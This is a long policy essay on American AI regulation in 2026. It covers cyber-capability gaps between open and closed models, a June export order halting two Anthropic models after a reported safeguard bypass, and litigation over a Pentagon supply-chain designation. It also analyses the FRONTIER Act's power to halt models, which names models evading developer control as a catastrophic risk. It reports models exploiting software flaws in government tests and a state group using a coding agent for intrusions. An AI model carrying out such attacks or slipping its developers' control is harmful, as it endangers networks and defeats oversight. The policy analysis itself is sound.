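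The measurements support part of this claim. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July the British government's AI Security Institute looked at hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, four months behind on short tasks, such as exploiting a particular flaw, and almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

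The gap may no longer be closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on its general index had widened slightly since October 2025. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to the model the British testers examined.

A gap in months is also a poor guide to danger, because abilities can jump in a short time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model announced in July. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded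 six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an even larger jump between closed models. On a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation OpenAI released in the summer, failed every time. A lead of a few months can therefore greatly change a model's ability to break into a network, so Uren's word "moot" is too strong. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will reach Fable's level by March 2027, up to nine months after Anthropic released Fable.

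### What a few months are worth

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears six months after a closed model is ready. If officials keep the closed model from the public for one month but let defenders use it, the defenders gain up to a month. If officials hold it back for a year, the defenders gain at most six months, and for the other six months the public lacks a model whose equivalent attackers already have.

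Defenders gain nothing from holding back a model if they can't use it either, as happened with Mythos 5 for two weeks in June. The argument that similar capabilities are available elsewhere is therefore strong against a long or general ban, but weak against a short delay during which defenders have access.

Some defenders can do much more in a month than others. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a hospital may own a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it. After the Astra results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they can't patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that the advice wasn't new. Organisations that have ignored it for years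 probably won't make good use of four extra weeks.

Finding flaws may no longer be the slow part of securing software. So many critical vulnerabilities became public in late October that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026) guessed that more people and money were going into repairs out of public view, and took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working. If repair is now the slow part, delaying a model's release for longer helps only if organisations also hire people to install the patches.

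Pushing users towards open-weight models also makes misuse harder to detect, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stranger's computer. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect this because the hackers were using its own service.

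Congress could try to close the gap by regulating the alternatives. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before companies can offer it on the American market. That would treat American developers more fairly and keep untested models out of large businesses, but a criminal could still download the weights. In July a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign, and that two of them were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

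The supply of foreign models might also shrink without any American rule. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a 7 July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about models that find vulnerabilities, since attackers can use them against Chinese networks.

### Allies and customers who can be cut off

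Foreign companies that used Fable 5 through a large cloud provider lost access when everyone else did, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (July 2026) that ad hoc American controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on its analysis and compare the order to American control of satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance.

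Sellers of substitutes quickly saw an opportunity in the order. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Training a large model takes longer than a few days, so the order probably changed the advertising more than the products. Chinese models were already popular. Fortune (2026) reported that they held the top four places that week on OpenRouter, a platform for using models from many developers, and that customers in developing countries liked their balance of price and performance.

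Governments are slower to switch models but may be harder to win back. RUSI lists a new European Union package on technological sovereignty, a plan by BAE Systems and other British companies for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and regional models in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen. Much of this began before June, but RUSI expects access restrictions to speed it up.

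Few of these governments can replace American models completely. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They see no other country on a credible path to independent frontier models. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a smaller state can run open-weight models on its own computers for sensitive government work. That is enough to keep basic services going after a cut-off, but it also means that an American ally's emergency system may well run on Chinese weights.

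Defenders of a federal power can answer that abolishing it wouldn't make foreign customers secure. A developer can withdraw a model for its own reasons or run out of money, and a Chinese supplier answers to Beijing. Allies may also prefer an American government that can stop a model from helping someone attack them. Most of the harm to them in June came from the lack of notice, published criteria and any exemption for friendly countries. Washington could promise all three by treaty or regulation and keep the power for real emergencies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of this kind, though their Galileo example suggests that allies will only partly believe such promises.

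### What the critics would accept

Castro would give CAISI more money to evaluate models in voluntary partnership with developers and have the government repair the insecure systems that attackers already exploit. These measures are useful whatever else Congress does, but they wouldn't prevent a developer from releasing a model despite an alarming test result.

Some critics doubt that the tests could justify a veto. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that officials can't certify a model as safe if its own developers can't predict how it will fail, and that a certificate would give people a false sense of security. AEI is right about certificates, but a tester can still show that a model will write working exploits for hospital software.

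Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises a different objection in remarks reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group. She says many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the period in which outside experts can't examine a model that the company is already using. A rule on testing and security inside the company would address her concern better than either a release licence or no rule.

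Most critics of prior approval would still have prosecutors punish misuse under existing hacking laws. Suing the developer is harder, because a hospital that was attacked would have to identify the model used, show that the developer had been careless, and persuade a court that the developer should pay for a stranger's crime. If the hospital lost only money, many courts would reject a negligence claim for that reason alone.

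The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability alone can fail to make people careful enough, because the damage may exceed what they can pay or the victims may never manage to sue them. Both problems are likely in a catastrophe, and American courts would struggle to collect anything from a foreign developer of open weights. Liability is much better suited to smaller, traceable harms, where it compensates victims without delaying products. To rely on it for the largest risks, Congress would at least have to write clearer rules on who pays and require developers to carry insurance.

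## What the record shows on speed, even-handedness and durability

Supporters of executive action say it is faster than legislation, while supporters of a standing statute say a statute treats companies more evenly and lasts longer. These claims are partly factual, and can be checked against decades of cases in aviation, food safety, foreign investment and export control.

### Making a law and acting under one

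In June the Commerce Department issued a binding letter less than five hours after a telephone call. Congress is far slower. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most capable models, and three years later Congress has not passed a licensing law. Congress can move faster on a narrow subject. The law on the sale of TikTok took 50 days from introduction to signature in spring 2024. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, took eleven months.

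But this comparison is unfair to Congress, because Commerce issued the June letter under a statute. Congress spent about six months of 2018 on that statute, the export-control law ECRA, and Commerce used it eight years later in an afternoon. A fairer comparison is between the letter and what other regulators do under emergency powers Congress has given them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had such a power since 1958, when Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which lets the agency issue a safety order with immediate effect in an emergency. Two years earlier, two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until their operators had inspected them by a method it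 approved. It approved one on 24 January, eighteen days later. The June order also lasted eighteen days, but any airline could read the FAA's order and see which aircraft it covered, what was wrong with them and what would end the grounding.

The FAA had been much slower with an earlier fault in the 737 MAX. In October 2018 a MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software had repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Nine days later the agency issued an emergency order on what pilots should do, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, while the FAA announced that the MAX was still airworthy. The FAA grounded it on 13 March,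 after most other regulators had acted, and kept it on the ground for twenty months.

That delay happened because FAA managers misjudged the risk, not because of a gap in the law. They misjudged it partly because they relied on Boeing for much of what they knew about the software. An AI regulator would rely on developers in the same way, whichever branch of government had written its rules.

Some recall powers work faster than others, mostly because some laws require a hearing before the order and others require it after. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall of food likely to cause serious illness or death. It must first invite the company to act. If the company refuses, the agency can stop distribution at once and must offer a hearing within two days. In spring 2018 it went through these steps in under a week with a Las Vegas company whose kratom, a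 herbal product, contained salmonella. The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually must hold the hearing first. In July 2021 it began a case to make Amazon take responsibility for dangerous goods that other sellers had stored in its warehouses, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. It issued its final order in January 2025.

Aviation is an imperfect guide to AI. Crash investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and a century of experience, and the FAA employs tens of thousands of people, while CAISI, the government's testing office for AI models, is small and short of money. Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI, because an emergency order on a model would have to leave out any part of the finding that attackers could use, whereas an order about a loose door panel on an aircraft can describe the fault in full.

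The claim that a statute would have been too slow in June can be tested. A log of 11 and 12 June would show when officials learned of the bypass, whether they tested it, and how long they spent choosing a legal basis. If most of the time went on the legal basis, a ready-made statutory procedure might have been faster than the letter. Officials could also take an old jailbreak report and time how long they need to write a finding that a judge would accept. If they can do it in a few hours, speed is no reason to avoid a statute. If it takes a week, Congress would have to let officials act first and write the finding afterwards.

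### The supply-chain designation

The public cannot tell whether officials singled out Anthropic in June, because the officials have not released their internal correspondence. There is better evidence from an earlier clash between the company and the administration, because a lawsuit made many of the documents public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

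Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

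On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The official justification, a four-page memo, came one business day later, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

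In law, a supply-chain risk is roughly the danger that somebody will tamper with technology the government buys. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Hegseth relied on two statutes with different definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. She pointed out that under Hegseth's announcement, a company that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. In Washington, three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses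 bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

Seventeen days is quick for a court, but that speed would have been little help to a company in Anthropic's position in June, when the whole order lasted 18 days.

The final rulings also reached opposite results. Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The table draws on Lin's order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

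| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a dispute over contract terms |
| Hearing before the designation | Necessary, since officials showed no urgency | Unnecessary, since officials had to act quickly |
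| Less drastic measures | No sign that officials considered any | The Secretary could choose a clean break |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Exclusion from defence work stands |

The two courts disagree most about motive. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and according to the memo, the company's risk level rose as it became more hostile "through the press". She also found that the stated danger had shrunk during the lawsuit. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but later conceded that the company has no access to a model once the military has deployed it, and that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

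Lin and the appeals judges drew opposite conclusions from the department's willingness to keep negotiating. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials did not believe their own warning. The appeals judges noted that the department had pursued the relationship even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, and took this as a sign that speech wasn't the problem. Both inferences are reasonable, since officials would not want another contract with a company if they really feared sabotage or if they only wanted to silence it.

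Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin suggests. The measures came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that was also the day Hegseth's deadline ran out. The breadth of the measures is much harder to explain without retaliation. If the department only wanted a supplier with no restrictions, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. It didn't need to stop civilian agencies from using Claude or order contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. The appeals judges did not have to justify those steps, because their case concerned only the narrower exclusion from defence work.

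One reasonable explanation for that narrower exclusion is that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. The appeals court went further and accepted it as a supply-chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they considered its training of Claude to refuse certain tasks a manipulation of the product.

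Every major developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so on this reading officials could exclude whichever ones they choose. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. National Law Review adds that even a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay might qualify as a risk.

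OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would be the best test of the motive for the ban. OpenAI announced the agreement within hours of the ban, and Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. If the agreement contains enforceable limits like the two Anthropic wanted, the charge of retaliation becomes much stronger. If it lets the department do anything lawful, the two companies were treated differently because they offered different terms.

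On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government "only had to win once", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and contractors that use Claude in defence work still risk breaching their contracts.

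In both designations, Hegseth used powers that Congress had granted, which suggests that a statute doesn't guarantee even treatment. Only the statute with the narrow definition gave Lin grounds to overturn his decision. Section 3252 also requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are unavailable. That requirement didn't stop Hegseth in March, but it gave the judge a specific condition to check in August.

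Lin's ruling also matters for any future export letter. She decided part of the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which ECRA prevents companies from using against such a letter. But her findings on free speech and due process rest on the Constitution, so a company could make the same arguments against a letter from Commerce. She also accepted evidence from outside the official record on the constitutional claims, which suggests that such a lawsuit could bring out documents officials have not released.

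### Whether officials treated similar models alike

Unlike the designation, which concerned how the military could use Claude, the June letter concerned how foreigners could use Fable 5, so the useful comparison here is between models. In Anthropic's tests, models from OpenAI and a Chinese developer matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and neither company is known to have received a letter. When OpenAI's next model was ready two weeks later, officials asked for a staged release. OpenAI's Astra models have since done far better than that model in British hacking tests, and no export letter about them has become public.

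Several innocent explanations fit these facts. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, while GPT-5.6 was not, so a request to OpenAI was enough. OpenAI also agreed to what officials asked, while Anthropic argued. Officials had a specific report about Fable 5 from a credible source and may not have had one about its competitors. Performance on a few tasks is also a poor measure of a model's overall capability. An official had rated other companies' existing models below Mythos, and a weaker model could reproduce everything in Amazon's report and still be unable to carry out a full attack.

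An uncharitable explanation is that officials were readier to act against Anthropic because they already resented it. Sacks denied this, but a senior official blamed the June controls on Anthropic's reaction, and the February announcements had also been about the company's attitude. But relations had improved since February. Lin's order records "productive and constructive" talks on the Mythos models between Amodei and White House officials in April, and notes press reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use one of the models. Commerce also lifted the June order within three weeks, which would be odd if the administration were trying to ruin the company.

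The evidence that officials treated similar models differently is fairly good, but the evidence about why is much weaker. CAISI could reduce the uncertainty by running the same tests on every leading model that was on sale on 12 June. Commerce could give the congressional committees a confidential list of its letters and informal requests to developers since April, including any that asked a competitor to fix a bypass. If officials learned of an equally serious bypass in another company's model and did nothing, the innocent explanations would be much less plausible.

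### How long orders and statutes last

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights, who held the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Reporting was to begin within 90 days. In September 2024 BIS, Commerce's export-control office, proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports.

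BIS never finished that regulation. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A final regulation would have taken longer to repeal but might not have lasted longer in practice, since BIS soon stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule just by announcing that it would stop.

Some of Biden's scheme survived. The testing office that Commerce set up after the order, since renamed CAISI, still examines models under voluntary agreements. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act. But the compulsory reports ended. When a new group of models alarmed the White House in spring 2026, it had to ask companies for information that the old order had required them to provide. The June order restored only a voluntary version.

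Other executive arrangements have lasted for decades. The rules for classifying secrets, on which the June order's cyber test depends, have rested mainly on executive orders since 1940. President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in May 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing their new wealth in American companies. The Committee could study these investments but not stop them, and by 1980 it had met only ten times.

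Congress gave CFIUS's work legal force in stages, usually after a controversy:

- In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, Congress let the President block a foreign takeover that threatened national security.
- In 2007, after a dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of operations at several American ports, it wrote the Committee itself into statute and required more reports to Congress.
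- In 2018 it extended reviews to some minority investments and made some notifications compulsory. It did this in the same defence bill that contained ECRA.

An executive order kept the Committee going for thirteen years, under presidents of both parties, while its role was only advisory. A 1988 statute then gave the President a specific power to block private deals. Reviews of AI models under the June order are also only advisory, so their legal position is like the Committee's in 1975. The 1988 statute did not bring complete stability. Congress had attached the blocking power to the Defense Production Act, so the power lapsed for about ten months when that Act expired in October 1990.

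Export controls ran on emergency orders for even longer. Congress let the Export Administration Act expire in August 1994, revived it in November 2000, and let it expire again nine months later. During both lapses, the second of which lasted until August 2018, presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Exporters continued to apply for licences, with good reason. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court had upheld convictions for sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during a shorter lapse in 1976.

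Under the emergency statute, fines for many violations were lower until Congress raised them in 2007, and Commerce's enforcement agents lost some of their police powers. The arrangement also stretched the meaning of "emergency", since the last of these emergencies lasted seventeen years.

CFIUS and the export regulations may make executive action look more durable than it is, because arrangements that survive are easier to remember than ones that a new president cancelled. Both also had broad support, since Republicans and Democrats wanted to keep weapons technology from rivals and exporters preferred familiar rules to uncertainty. Biden's AI order had much less support, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. How long an order lasts seems to depend mainly on whether the next president supports it.

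Statutes formally last longer than executive actions, but a president can decline to enforce them. The TikTok law took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, on strict conditions. On 20 January Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed that instruction repeatedly until a sale closed a year later. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed over his veto in January 2021, requires companies to tell the Treasury who really owns them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, and these were almost all the companies the law had covered. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

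The TikTok law still influenced companies while officials ignored it. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for more than three weeks after Trump's instruction, until the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would face no penalty. The law allowed fines of up to $5,000 for each user, and a later administration might have tried to collect them. Once Trump revoked Biden's order, companies had no similar reason to keep sending reports under it.

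A statute is therefore a more reliable way to restrain officials than to make them act. If Congress limits an order against a model to 30 days, the developer can go to court if the order is enforced for longer. If Congress tells an agency to test models and the agency does the minimum, probably nobody has the right to sue. A duty on developers falls in between, because they may comply for fear that the next administration will enforce it, even if the current one has lost interest.

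The next change of president will be the main test of how durable AI rules are, but the Commerce Department already knows which developers reported large training runs under Biden's order, and whether they kept sharing the same information voluntarily after the duty to report ended in January 2025. If most of them did, the legal form mattered less than supporters of a statute believe. If the reports stopped, those supporters have a strong argument for putting the duty in a statute.

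## The power to halt a model in the bills before Congress

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training, selling or internally using a frontier model. Export law at most lets the Secretary keep a model from foreign persons, while a section 8 order could also deny Americans access and could cover a model that has never left the company that built it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes temporary orders, a hearing and court review, all of which are in the bill's text. But even the shorter kind of order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

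### What the Secretary must find

The Secretary needs to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

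- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack can do damage on this scale. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, at more than $10 billion. But much of that was sales that companies lost while they rebuilt their computers, and a court might not count those as damage to property. The bill explicitly excludes a fall in share prices.

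The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close, even if any deaths would come later. If a model could help someone make a pathogen over the next two years, the risk is arguably present today. That reading makes sense for biological weapons, because acting only when an attack is near would be too late. But it also lets a Secretary use an emergency power against a slow danger that an ordinary regulation could handle.

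A full finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he or she must apply them and attach the resulting technical assessment. Otherwise no assessment is required, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods. A Secretary who prepares properly by publishing them therefore has more to do in an emergency than one who doesn't. Congress could correct this by requiring the Secretary to publish methods. Daniel King defends the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. He suggests that CAISI, Commerce's testing office, could supply methods that government and industry would both respect.

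### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists and without a technical assessment. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless he explains in writing that the danger is too close for that. In that case, he must promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. The bill sets no minimum period for any of these steps, so a Secretary could claim that a telephone call and a 90-minute deadline were enough.

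An order must name the developer and the models, describe with "reasonable particularity" what creates the risk, and set out the restrictions and a timeline for compliance. It must also state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The order applies automatically to modified versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That could include a cloud company that sells the model, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights.

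A final order requires the full written finding. The Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force, and only after he has decided any appeal by the developer or the time for appealing has passed. The final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. He doesn't need new evidence, so he can extend an order if the danger hasn't changed. He can't avoid making a finding by issuing one provisional order after another, because a second one must rest on materially different facts.

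The Secretary must lift an order, or part of one, once the stated criteria are met or the risk is no longer imminent and catastrophic. A developer can request this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is weaker at getting the Secretary to issue an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the Canary Institute's website, points out that only the private assessors licensed under the bill would have to alert the Secretary. They must do so within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but they assess only the largest developers, roughly five companies. Smaller developers report incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on. Even after a referral, the Secretary may choose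 not to act. The Under Secretary would also have no power to subpoena documents, no fixed term and no dedicated budget.

### Who hears the objection

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary, or a hearing officer he chooses, must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in the federal rules for suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a low standard, and the Secretary would be applying it to his own decision.

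The Secretary must also give the developer all the information he relied on. The provisions on publication and reports to Congress make allowances for classified material, but this one does not. That is generous to developers and probably a drafting mistake. A Secretary who had learned from a spy that Russian hackers were using a model might leave that out of his reasons and rely on weaker evidence that he could hand over. It would be better to let developers' staff with security clearances see the classified part.

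No judge may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, and if he never does, no judge may review it at all. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order as arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, and the losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A company can't challenge an export letter as arbitrary or capricious, so for final orders, section 8 is a clear improvement for developers.

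The bill may be worse than export law on provisional orders. It lets a company go to court at once to claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. But read literally, it makes a company wait for a final order before claiming that officials used a valid power to punish its speech, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. A judge would probably look for a way around this, but Congress should not rely on that when one more clause would settle it.

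### The June order under section 8

Suppose section 8 had been law when Commerce acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The table applies its deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Date in June's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce sends the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees | 3 days | 15 June |
| Anthropic asks for a hearing | 10 days | 22 June at the latest |
| Secretary answers a request to lift the order | 14 days from the request | 26 June, if Anthropic asked at once |
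| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days from the request | 12 July, if Anthropic asked at once |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes first | 27 July, or 19 July after an immediate request |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | 90 days from its issue | Late October |

Commerce lifted the actual order on 30 June. A provisional order under section 8 could have covered the entire episode with at least 19 days left. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not have had to make a full finding or defend his reasons before a judge, and he might not even have had to decide the hearing.

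He would still have needed a preliminary determination. On 12 June he had Amazon's report of one bypass. To connect that bypass to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, he would have had to suppose that it reached further than Amazon's researchers had shown, that attackers would find it, and that it would give them much more than they already had. An official could honestly have supposed all of this that day, but defending it as a written finding in July, after weeks of tests, would have been much harder.

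Anthropic's main evidence, that competing models found the same bugs, would have had an uncertain effect. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and anybody could use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But the bill's separate exception for publicly accessible information applies only when the source is not a foundation model. Commerce could therefore argue that Congress didn't want one developer's model to excuse another's. That argument has some merit, because otherwise nobody could halt a dangerous model once a competitor had released a similar one. Congress should say which reading it wants, since this was the central factual dispute in June.

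Lutnick would also have had to explain each model's risk separately, because the public could use only Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards. A single sentence about "the Mythos or Fable models" wouldn't have described either risk with reasonable particularity.

An order under section 8 could have been much narrower than the letter. The section lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels, and make a restriction depend on whether a specified safeguard is in place. He could have ordered Anthropic to block vulnerability research on Fable 5 until a new classifier stopped Amazon's technique, without affecting other uses. He could have suspended the specific Mythos partners he distrusted. Because the power doesn't depend on an export, he would have had no reason to ask about anyone's nationality, and Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on the repair.

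But nothing would have forced him to choose a narrow order, because the bill doesn't require him to consider milder measures before stopping a model completely. The closest substitute is the duty to lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have invoked that duty for its own staff on the first day and had an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted some of them. For a hospital or a software company that uses the model every day, two weeks is a long time to wait for a correction the Secretary could have made at the start.

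The public would have learned more, because the Secretary must publish his reasons for lifting a provisional order, with redactions, though he doesn't have to publish the order itself. Lutnick would have had to explain on 26 and 30 June what had changed. Anthropic wouldn't have had to guess what officials wanted, because the order would have described the fix.

Denying developers access to a court for the full 45 days is hard to justify. A judge can review an order while the tests continue, even though testers need time to establish what a model can do and Anthropic took more than two weeks to announce its new classifier. Letting developers challenge a provisional order after, say, ten days would still allow the Secretary to act the same afternoon.

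### The exclusivity clause and a letter about diversion

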